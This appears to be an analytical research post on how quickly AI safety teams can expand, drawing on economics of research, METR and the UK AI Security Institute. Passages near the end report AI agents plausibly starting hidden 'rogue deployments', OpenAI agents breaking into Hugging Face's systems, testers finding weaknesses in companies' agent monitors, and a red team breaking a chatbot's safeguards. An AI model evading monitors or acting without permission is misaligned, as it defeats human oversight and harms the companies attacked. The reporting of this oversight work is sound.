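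Data from companies are even less conclusive. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases could not establish whether larger software projects were more or less productive. None of these studies measures whether the work was worth doing, which matters even more in research than in software.

### Penrose's limit on how fast an organisation can grow

The overhead calculation covers a team's size but not how fast it grows. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm can expand only as quickly as its existing managers can plan the expansion and absorb the new people. The firm can hire more managers, but they need time working with the existing ones to learn how the firm works and whose judgement to trust.

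Suppose a research manager has six established staff who each take up 10 per cent of the manager's time, leaving 40 per cent for expansion. If recruiting a newcomer and settling them in takes 20 per cent over a year, the manager can add two people, and the group grows by a third. The next year, the eight established staff take up 80 per cent, which leaves time for only one newcomer, and growth falls to 12.5 per cent. Growth can speed up again only when somebody else is ready to manage.

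As with research supervisors, this limits how fast the firm can grow but not how large it can become. Even firms with plenty of money face this limit, because they cannot buy experience of working in their own organisation.

Penrose's argument implies that a firm that grows unusually fast in one period should tend to slow down in the next. Tan and Mahoney (2005) found this pattern among Japanese firms expanding in the United States. Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011) found that Swedish firms that had recently grown by hiring then grew more slowly, while those that had bought other companies tended to hire faster afterward. One explanation is that an acquired company brings managers who already know how to work together.

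A slowdown after a fast year is weak evidence by itself, because an exceptional year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. The difference between hiring and acquisition is stronger evidence, although firms that can afford acquisitions may also be healthier in other ways. It suggests that AI safety teams may strain their managers less by recruiting a small group that has already worked together than by recruiting the same number of strangers.

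### Shortages of managers and operations staff

Safety organisations start looking for managers at about the size expected from the overhead calculation. In MATS's 2024 interviews, summarised in a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted people to run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised managers and good communicators.

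People who can manage safety research are hard to find. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck and adds that the field lacks executives. Research managers need some familiarity with safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. Many people familiar with the research would rather do it than manage it.

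Employers could choose from more candidates if research managers did not have to be researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, but staff at MATS say that a research manager needs enough technical knowledge and research experience to give useful feedback. They may differ partly because the job varies. At MATS, some fellows want detailed technical discussion, others need help with scheduling, and others mostly want someone to talk to about the strain of the programme. An organisation with several managers could divide these tasks between a technical lead and a professional manager from outside the field.

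Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reports that fellows on average think research management helps them get 18 per cent more done. By this rough estimate, a manager of six fellows would add about as much work as one more fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan considers the 18 per cent plausible but is not sure it can be taken at face value. Fellows cannot observe how they would have done without a manager, and they may be generous to someone who has helped them.

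Research managers also need managers. At MATS, senior research managers lead teams of three or four. If one senior manager leads four others, each with six fellows, the five managers support 24 fellows and add about 4.3 fellows' worth of work, or 0.86 per manager. This estimate leaves out the support that senior managers give directly to fellows and mentors. The case for research managers is stronger than these figures suggest if mentors' time is the real constraint, because a manager who takes over scheduling and morale frees a mentor to guide more people, which an extra fellow would not do.

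Operations staff, who run an organisation's finances, recruitment, offices and legal affairs, are also in short supply. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argues that capable juniors could become programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders, but have no clear route into these jobs. They take research fellowships instead, because employers recognise these fellowships, and become researchers even when research does not suit them.

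In interviews published in 2026, people who run safety organisations described some of the consequences. Some researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty. One organisation had put people without an operations background in charge of operations, and then had to correct their work and train them. At another, which was six years old, nobody had recorded how earlier decisions were made, so a staff member had to reconstruct the history by asking former employees one by one. Good records would have prevented this coordination overhead, which grows each time someone leaves. The shortage is uneven, though. The leader of one small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because a personal referral had recently filled the gap.

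Large organisations also have the headcount limits that some employers described to MATS. A company or government department commonly approves a fixed number of posts for each team in a budget period. This holds back teams that have managers to spare, and it can cause bad hiring if a manager expects to lose any post still empty at the end of the period. A team would do better to hire when its supervisors are free, but the parent organisation would have to let it carry unused posts forward.

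### The case for starting new organisations

If management capacity limits how fast existing organisations can grow, the field could grow faster by creating new ones. The founder of Apollo Research, then a new organisation, made this case in 2023 based on its first hiring round. Far more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could employ. The founder guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as jobs, depending on how much training employers would provide.

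One objection was that new organisations would need research leaders and mentors, who were already scarce. The founder replied that people learn to lead by doing it. Many researchers who had never run a programme could probably direct three to ten people, starting with replications or extensions of other groups' work while they developed their own ideas. They would make mistakes, but they would get no practice at leading if they stayed in junior posts or could not find a job. In Penrose's terms, a new organisation can turn people into managers when existing organisations would not have promoted them for years.

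The founder also thought failure would do little harm, because members of a group that closed after a year would have learned something and could apply elsewhere. One suggestion was to give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person to try for a year.

This argument is strongest when the people involved would otherwise be outside the field. It is weaker when a founder leaves a senior research post, because an existing team loses a supervisor.

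Small organisations also duplicate administrative work. Suppose 40 people form five organisations of eight, each with a director and one operations person, which leaves 30 people to do research. A single organisation of 40 might need only four people in those roles, leaving 36 researchers. Separate organisations may also duplicate research without knowing it. But they can act without first agreeing with one another, and one group's mistaken strategy does not bind the rest.

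Events since 2023 support part of the argument. Apollo is still operating, and the UK AI Security Institute, which also began in 2023, had more technical safety researchers than Anthropic in McAleese's 2025 count. New organisations can create jobs, although the institute is not a typical one because it has state funding and access to the leading companies.

They have not ended the shortage of supervisors, although it might have been worse without them. The founder was confident that good operations staff were easy to find, which also looks optimistic given the accounts from 2026. Funders are searching for founders, which suggests that people able and willing to start an organisation are scarce too.

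### Los Alamos

The strongest counterexample to a strict limit on growth is the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. It grew from a few dozen scientists in the spring of 1943 to more than 2,000 staff by the summer of 1945, while still solving several problems that nobody had solved before.

The laboratory trained newcomers quickly. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five introductory lectures on what was and wasn't yet known about building a bomb. Edward Condon wrote them up as a short document, later known as *The Los Alamos Primer*, which the laboratory gave to scientists who arrived afterwards. A few hours of lectures by one expert could therefore serve hundreds of people. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, also held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems, although the army would have preferred to keep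 the groups apart for secrecy.

Los Alamos also changed direction while it was growing. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would begin its chain reaction too early in the planned gun design, which fired one piece of material into another. The alternative, implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides and was far harder to achieve. In August, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around this problem, creating a division for weapon physics under Robert Bacher and another for explosives under George Kistiakowsky. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb about 11 months later, on 16 July 1945.

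Few research organisations have had such favourable conditions. The war had interrupted other research, so Oppenheimer could recruit many of the world's best physicists at once. Some came in groups that already knew how to work together, including Robert Wilson's team from Princeton, whose project had just ended. The army supplied technically trained soldiers, and the laboratory had nearly the highest priority for money and materials. Newcomers had already learned much of what they needed to know, because it was established physics.

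The work also divided well. Once the laboratory had settled on implosion, separate groups could study explosive lenses, detonators and the behaviour of plutonium, each with a fairly clear idea of what the others needed. Apollo's founder used the Manhattan Project's total staff of about 130,000 to argue that AI safety should be far larger, but most of those people built and ran factories that produced the bomb's materials.

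A safety organisation could easily copy Los Alamos's introductory lectures, shared written guide and open meetings, and could recruit existing teams where possible. The supply of trained people and the clear goal would be harder to copy. Everyone at Los Alamos could see whether the test had worked, whereas safety researchers often disagree about what would count as success.

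## Which research can be divided among more people

AI safety research does not always divide among people as well as the work at Los Alamos did, but some of it divides easily. Suppose a team has to test ten AI models for 30 dangerous abilities. None of the 300 tests depends on the result of another, so 30 people can finish them in about a third of the time ten people would need.

Deciding which abilities to test for is harder to divide among several people. A researcher tries a definition of a dangerous ability, finds that it misses something, and revises it. A second person cannot start the revision until someone has found what the first version misses.

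In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI safety, suggests, as a rule of thumb, that observing how current systems behave can be divided among many people working at the same time. Work that needs a new theory or the right concepts mostly has to happen in order. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation on a flawed framework before someone can replace it.

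Soares places much current research in between. One reader gave interpretability as an example. Finding a good way to interpret a new kind of model may take a series of steps that each build on the last, but hundreds of people might then be able to apply the method to different parts of the model.

### Amdahl's law

Most projects include some work that can be divided among more people and some that can't. Suppose a team needs two weeks to decide what a test should measure and eight weeks to run it on many models. Twice as many people could run the tests in four weeks but would still need two weeks to decide what to measure, so the project would take six weeks instead of ten. With ten times as many people, it would take 2.8 weeks.

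The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Let s be the share of the project's original duration that extra people cannot shorten. With n times the staff, that part still takes s, while the rest takes (1 − s)/n. The speed-up is therefore

1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

| Share that cannot be divided (s) | Speed-up with twice the staff | Speed-up with ten times the staff | Highest possible speed-up |
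|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, because even unlimited staff could only reduce the time spent on the divisible part to zero. The example team has doubled its headcount, but weaker hires and coordination overhead limit its output to about 1.51 times the original. With n = 1.51 and s = 20 per cent, the team would complete a single project 1.37 times as fast.

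As a team grows, shortening the steps that cannot be divided eventually saves more time than hiring more people. In the ten-week project, a team that already has ten times the staff would save 0.4 weeks by doubling in size. It would save a full week by deciding what to measure in one week instead of two, perhaps by reusing a colleague's earlier design.

Amdahl's law applies to the time needed to finish one project, not to a team's total output. A team with many unrelated questions can assign new researchers to questions nobody has started and answer more each year, although each question takes as long as before. The law's limit on speedup matters most when progress depends on one particular result.

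The formula also assumes that nobody can do the divisible work during the steps that cannot be divided. A toy model in Soares's 2022 post drops this assumption. In the model, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, and the other 100 form four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Twenty people could finish everything in 50 years and 40 people in 25 years, but 400 people would also need 25 years.

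In this model, there would be just enough time if AI as capable as people were 26 years away. Soares argues that losing two of those years would then be fatal, even in exchange for all 900 years of divisible research. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to hiring. Once a team has enough people for the divisible work, further hires will not produce a result sooner if it depends on a longer chain of steps.

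### Do alignment researchers stack?

In 2023 Soares went further and argued that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, do not seem to "stack". Soares meant that adding more of them does little to shorten the time to a solution. The argument is about the few people who have their own vision of how to solve the problem. Soares thinks the range of possible approaches is so wide that each new visionary tends to start in a new direction instead of advancing someone else's. Research partners and operational support can speed each of them up only a little.

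Soares illustrated this with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every visionary's approach works, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many others join.

One reply is that most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so more researchers raise the chance that at least one is working on a direction that succeeds. If each direction has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, ten directions give a 40 per cent chance that at least one works, and 20 give 64 per cent. But the extra researchers do not help if every successful direction still takes 30 years and only 15 years are left.

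The other reply is that some directions may finish sooner than others. The table compares three assumptions about how long a direction takes. In each case the average is 30 years, every direction eventually works, and all of them start at once.

| Directions pursued | Every direction takes 30 years | Anything from 10 to 50 years is equally likely | The chance of success is the same every year |
|---|---|---|---|
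| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 18 years | 7.5 years |
| 9 | 30 years | 14 years | 3.3 years |
| 19 | 30 years | 12 years | 1.6 years |

The figures are the average number of years until the first success. In the second column, adding researchers does not shorten the wait. In the third, the first few extra directions shorten it by many years, but it never falls below ten years, however many are added. In the last, extra researchers help in full proportion to their number, because doubling the number of directions halves the wait.

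The dispute therefore depends on the shortest time in which a promising direction could succeed. If that time is close to the average, Soares is right that more visionaries will not produce a solution sooner. If a few directions could succeed in three or four years, it is worth paying many people to look for them. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has yet completed a solution.

Both replies also assume that the new researchers will try different things. One person who disagreed with Soares thought that many more people had research intuitions worth following, but believed they had to fit someone else's idea of safety research to be paid. If so, an employer or funder who wants variety has to let some recruits choose their own direction, although many of them will lack the research taste to choose well.

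Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues that a short deadline is a reason to do more research in parallel, because existing teams may not have time to carry out their plans one after another. Kidd also wants the field to pursue approaches that would fail for different reasons. Soares agrees that time is short but concludes that researchers should protect the time available for slow theoretical work.

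A reader of the 2022 post objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as wartime projects showed. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that a huge number of engineers could help once it is. The disagreement matters for hiring because a team that already knows which tests or safeguards it wants to build can use many engineers now, whatever the answer about visionaries.

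### When researchers duplicate each other's work

Even when work divides well, two people may unknowingly do the same part of it. Economists usually describe the resulting loss with a formula from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* by Charles Jones (1995), who is not the Jones who studied the burden of knowledge. Earlier models had implied that economic growth should speed up as the amount of research increased, and Jones showed that data from industrialised countries contradicted them.

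Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the formula as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as a field advances, and λ measures how well simultaneous research effort adds up. A is the same just before and just after an expansion, so everything except the L term cancels out when the two rates of progress are compared. The speed-up is therefore the factor by which effort grows, raised to the power λ.

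Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. In the second case, one more researcher adds half as much as the average researcher. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. It can happen by accident, when two people independently find the same improvement to an inkjet printer, or deliberately, when companies race for the same patent.

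In this formula, the example team's 1.51-fold increase in output is its increase in effort. With λ at 0.75, the team's speed-up is 1.51^0.75, or about 1.36. With λ at 0.5, it is about 1.23, so doubling the headcount makes the team about 23% faster.

The right value of λ is very uncertain. Jones and Williams derive a plausible lower limit of about 0.5 from figures for the American economy. They multiply the return on research spending (at least 30 per cent) by the share of output spent on research (at least 2.2 per cent) and divide by annual productivity growth (1.25 per cent). They also mention an estimate of about 0.2 based on patents, but doubt it because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists published estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. For the example team, those extremes would mean speed-ups of 1.04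 and 1.42.

Erdil and colleagues explain that the estimates vary so much because researchers often cannot tell which inputs caused the progress they observe. In many of the cases they examined, no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference. This is more because the data are weak than because research is useless. They also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

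Published values of λ may include some losses that the example has already subtracted. If an economist measures effort by headcount, the estimate will include weaker hires and coordination overhead as well as duplication. Measured this way, the example team would appear to have a λ of about 0.6 even if nobody duplicated any work, because 2^0.6 is about 1.51. If a published λ of 0.5 already includes all these losses, doubling the headcount gives a speed-up of 2^0.5, or 1.41, instead of 1.23.

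Estimates of λ based on spending have a different problem. Spending can rise because researchers' wages rise, as Goolsbee found, and it covers equipment as well as people. An employer who adds staff without adding equipment may gain less than these estimates predict.

Another weakness of the formula is that it sets no limit on speed. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times the effort gives nearly 32 times the speed, whereas Amdahl's law with s at 20 per cent gives 4.8. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds unlimited speed implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

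Trammell argues that the ceiling depends on the tools for dividing work and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. In a safety team, a shared library of tests or a searchable record of failed experiments could help in a similar way. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and resources has usually held technology back more than a lack of such tools. That favours hiring for an expansion as modest as the example team's, but the ceiling matters more for very large expansions, such as those AI agents might allow.

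### What happens in crowded fields

Duplication is one cost of a larger field. Limited attention may be another, because a new idea helps other researchers only if they notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the leading papers changed more slowly in larger fields. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field published 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

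Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which discourages unusual ideas. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete with each other and none spreads through the whole field.

They also measured how "disruptive" papers were. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. The table gives their estimates of the share of papers in the top 5 per cent for disruption, and the number of papers this implies.

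| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

In larger fields, a much smaller share of papers is highly disruptive, but the number of such papers is higher. A hundred times as many papers come with nearly seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4. The larger fields therefore produced more new directions, but with many more papers for each one.

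These are correlations, and larger fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Citations also measure attention, which is only loosely related to whether a field is solving its problems.

AI safety publishes far fewer than 100,000 papers a year, but many of its papers compete for readers with the rest of artificial intelligence, which is among the ten largest subjects in the data. An expanding team could reduce this problem by paying someone to read, summarise and replicate other groups' work, which would also help its researchers avoid repeating that work by accident.

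The end of the Soviet Union provides a more direct test of what happens when many able researchers arrive at once. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), studied over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians.

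Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades, so the newcomers were concentrated in certain subjects. Soviet authors had written 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on the newcomers' subjects with Americans who did not.

After 1992, American mathematicians whose earlier work fully overlapped with Soviet mathematics published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose work did not overlap at all. Over 17 years, that is 2.2 fewer papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in that time. Papers by Soviet émigrés roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much. Citations rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

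The number of research jobs in mathematics hardly changed. Departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in the 1990–91 academic year and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank. Some American mathematicians moved to universities where they had less time for research, and others left for fields such as finance. This may have happened because research jobs were scarce, rather than because mathematics had run out of problems that more people could work on.

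Along with competition for jobs, competition for journal space and readers seems to have mattered. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the losses were larger where more Soviet mathematicians settled, and also where local mathematicians published more in internationally shared journals.

A safety team that hires 20 people creates 20 jobs, so it avoids the main difficulty American mathematicians faced. It can still run into a similar limit if the new researchers need something that does not grow with headcount, such as a supervisor's time or access to computers.

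### Computing power per researcher

Much technical safety research involves training or running AI models, which takes many specialised chips. An organisation's budget for this computing power is usually fixed for a given period, so doubling the staff without increasing the budget halves each researcher's share.

Suppose each of the example team's original 20 researchers can plan and analyse two experiments a month, and the team has enough computing power to run 60. Before it expands, the team runs 40 a month, two thirds of what its computing power allows. If 20 equally able researchers join, the team can plan and analyse 80 but run only 60, so the number of experiments grows by half instead of doubling. The first ten hires add as many experiments per person as the existing staff, but they use up the spare computing power, so the next ten add none.

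The extra staff could still help by choosing experiments more carefully or analysing results in more depth. They could also make each experiment a quarter smaller, which would let the team run all 80, but this works only if the smaller experiments are nearly as informative. Participants in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagreed about how informative smaller experiments are in AI research generally. One held that, past a certain point, an experiment a tenth of the size might teach researchers only a tenth as much. Another found such a steep drop implausible.

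Whether safety research can be divided among more people probably depends on the research question. A team can often find a bug in its method with a small model, but a small model may never show the deceptive behaviour the team wants to study in a large one. Researchers who work on theory or policy need little computing power, so a shortage of it hardly affects them.

A team about to expand should check how much of its computing budget it already uses. If researchers often wait for chips, spending the next $500,000 on computing power may achieve more than spending it on salaries. If chips sit idle because there are too few people to plan experiments, hiring is the better use of the money.

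### Staff numbers, quality and time

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies to show how the number of staff, their quality and the time they have jointly affect research. Each company has ten million chip-years of computing in total, but they use it over very different periods.

| Company | Staff | Quality of researchers | Time available |
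|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | None above today's median at a leading AI company | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | The usual mix at a leading AI company | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The post argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp's disadvantages would be crippling should also expect AutomatedCorp's advantages to help a great deal. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

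Staff numbers rise fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second because Greenblatt and Lifland assume that large workforces are harder to use. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, each increase in staff multiplies progress by a little over 3. If the effects of staff numbers, time and quality multiply, staff numbers account for a factor of about 3 in the tenfold gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and time and quality together account for another factor of at least 3.

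The comparison may not work equally well in both directions. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water would add little without more land. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much for AI research, because the field has kept making progress while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. But that growth is weaker evidence about what happens when only the workforce grows.

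The thought experiment is about automating AI research, and its numbers are guesses. It still helps with hiring decisions because it separates the number of researchers, the time they have, and their quality, which people often treat as one thing. Hiring increases the number of researchers, but it cannot give a team more years before a deadline, and it usually lowers average quality. Greenblatt and Lifland add that AI companies cannot get much faster or much better employees simply by paying more.

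The exponent of 0.3 is also deliberately severe. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant says 0.4 is around the harshest figure they had heard of. A safety team of 20 or 40 is much smaller than any of the three companies, so it should lose less from each doubling if the penalty grows with size. It could still lose more on a project where the next step depends on one person's unfinished idea.

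## What happened when AI safety organisations expanded quickly

In 2026, METR and the UK AI Security Institute both had more money than they could quickly spend on salaries, but still had trouble recruiting. Experienced people were scarce, although an organisation could temporarily avoid the shortage by hiring from others in the field. AI companies grew much faster than either organisation, and the companies' progress sped up at the same time.

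### METR's growth and pay

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that the team would become a separate organisation. It had 30 people in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile. When Beth Barnes spoke to Business Insider that summer, it had 35. These are round figures, but they imply that METR grew by about a sixth in three or four months. McAleese estimated that technical safety as a whole grew by 21 per cent in a year.

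Barnes said then that METR was limited by a lack of people, not money, but money had been a constraint not long before. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes had called growing the team the central constraint, but said recruiting depended partly on fundraising because pay at AI companies was rising steeply.

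According to METR's *Updates*, METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Those six months began in February, so METR had probably raised much of the money by the time Barnes said in an interview that money was not the problem, although Business Standard describes it as arriving after the interview. The $71 million would pay 35 people the highest salary METR was advertising, $503,000, for about four years.

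The shortage of people also began before the funding increased. When METR recruited machine-learning engineers in May 2024, it said that its tests of AI research ability were limited mainly by a lack of staff with research experience. The extra funding seems to have made this shortage more visible.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its salaries are close to those at AI companies but that it has no shares to offer. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A nonprofit cannot match the gain on shares like these by raising a salary from $400,000 to $500,000. Painter thought that more company employees would join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly.

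METR could probably recruit faster by lowering its standards. Its usual process combines coding tests, take-home tasks and interviews with a paid trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*. A two-day trial can show how someone handles a defined problem, but employers told MATS Research that even three months was often too short to tell whether someone could do independent research. METR therefore takes a risk whenever it hires someone it doesn't already know to work independently.

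Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, also told Business Insider that the shortage limited the number of questions METR could study, especially about how AI models reason internally. He hoped the whole field would grow to ten times its size.

### Where METR found its recruits

METR used several sources of staff that avoid some of the usual drawbacks of hiring. Between March and June 2026, it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, and recruited an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The contractors already knew METR's systems, so they needed less onboarding. A good chief operating officer can also reduce the time researchers spend on administration.

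Some recruits did important work soon after arriving. Ajeya Cotra, a recent recruit to METR who had worked on AI at Coefficient Giving since at least 2018, was responsible for writing METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

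In late August two researchers left company safety teams to join METR. Josh Engels came from Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Joe Benton came from Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that the public will not support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and that independent checks could change this. METR's November list of technical staff also includes Ryan Greenblatt, whose forum profile gives his job as chief scientist at Redwood Research.

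A recruit like this adds far more in the first year than a beginner does. Each newcomer on the example team produces 4.2 units in that year but takes up 2.4 units of supervision, a net gain of 1.8. A researcher who matches the existing team from the first day and needs no supervision adds 12. The field gains much less, because the researcher's old employer loses up to 12 units. Benton does, however, expect to be more useful at METR.

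Barnes had tried to avoid hiring people away from other safety work. In an online discussion before these recruits arrived, Barnes said that only two or three METR employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic named more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years, and Barnes conceded that the claim was overstated. They were partly counting different things, because many of the people on the critic's list had been students, grantmakers or organisers whose first full-time technical safety job was at METR. Most of them, though, would probably have done something else useful in the field if METR hadn't hired them.

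METR also loses people to AI companies. A researcher known for METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete left for OpenAI after about 1.7 years. They wanted to study how far AI can speed up its own development, and expected to do this better with OpenAI's internal data. They also said METR was badly short of capacity, and thought most research engineers could do more good at METR than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

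### What METR produced as it grew

METR posted to its *Updates* page more than twice as often from August to 5 November 2026 (six entries) as in the first seven months of the year (five entries), not counting notices about funding, security and confidentiality. The number of entries is a poor measure of research, because the page omits several of METR's largest reports and a Senate testimony counts as much as a long investigation.

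The new recruits can explain only a little of the increase, because some arrived at the end of August and much of the work would have started earlier. Demand for METR's work also jumped after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate.

Some of METR's most useful work needed very few people. One staff member spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both companies had to grant deep access, and the testers had to be skilled enough to use it. With more people this skilled, METR could run such reviews at several companies at once, but twenty junior staff at one company would probably add little.

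METR may also need to grow just to keep up. In its November study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If each test takes twice as much work to build, a team that does twice as much work will produce only as many tests as before.

### The UK AI Security Institute

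The British government announced the institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. It had added about 40 people a year, and almost nobody had worked there for more than two and a half years. McAleese counted 50 technical researchers there in 2025, which suggests that about half the staff do technical work, though the two figures are several months apart and neither is official.

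Many of the recruits already knew the subjects they would work on. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Someone who has spent years studying dangerous pathogens can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making one would work. Joining the institute was a much smaller change than most changes of field, so these recruits probably lost less of their competence than Hill and colleagues' findings on large pivots would suggest.

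The institute also gave responsibility to young researchers. Xander Davies, who leads a "red team" that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, was 25 when the Times visited. His team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

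The institute's work suits fast growth better than most safety research does. One group can test a model's knowledge of biology while another tests its hacking ability, and both can usually tell whether an attack succeeded. The institute's experience is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a team trying to invent a new alignment method could expand.

Recruiting was still difficult. Apart from senior leaders, staff could earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), 39 per cent of METR's highest advertised salary. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests a limited stay. If people leave after two or three years, the institute will keep losing them at about the time they become able to supervise others.

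The institute's budget is large compared with its pay. The equivalent American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. At the Times's exchange rate, the institute therefore has about £60 million a year, or £600,000 per employee. Even if all 100 employees earned £145,000, their salaries would use less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover all other spending, including grants to outside researchers. METR lists the institute as one of its funders.

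The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, on top of £360 million in existing public funding. Unless the government also raises the pay ceiling, the institute cannot use the new money to outbid companies for individual researchers. It could instead create more posts at existing salaries, buy computing power or give other organisations grants for research. Grants may be the quickest option, but the groups receiving them are also short of experienced staff.

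Leadership is another possible constraint. In August 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, began to divide her time between that job and a new one as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the government notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In May 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). There is no evidence that these changes slowed the research, but if Penrose is right, an organisation adding 40 people a year has little management time to spare.

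The institute's duties are growing along with its funding. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will publish details of new international standards for AI safety before the next G20 meeting, and the Prime Minister has offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. Suppose these duties occupy ten of its 50 technical researchers. If each new hire eventually produces 70% as much as an existing researcher, the institute would need about 14 hires to restore its previous research output, not counting the effort of training them.

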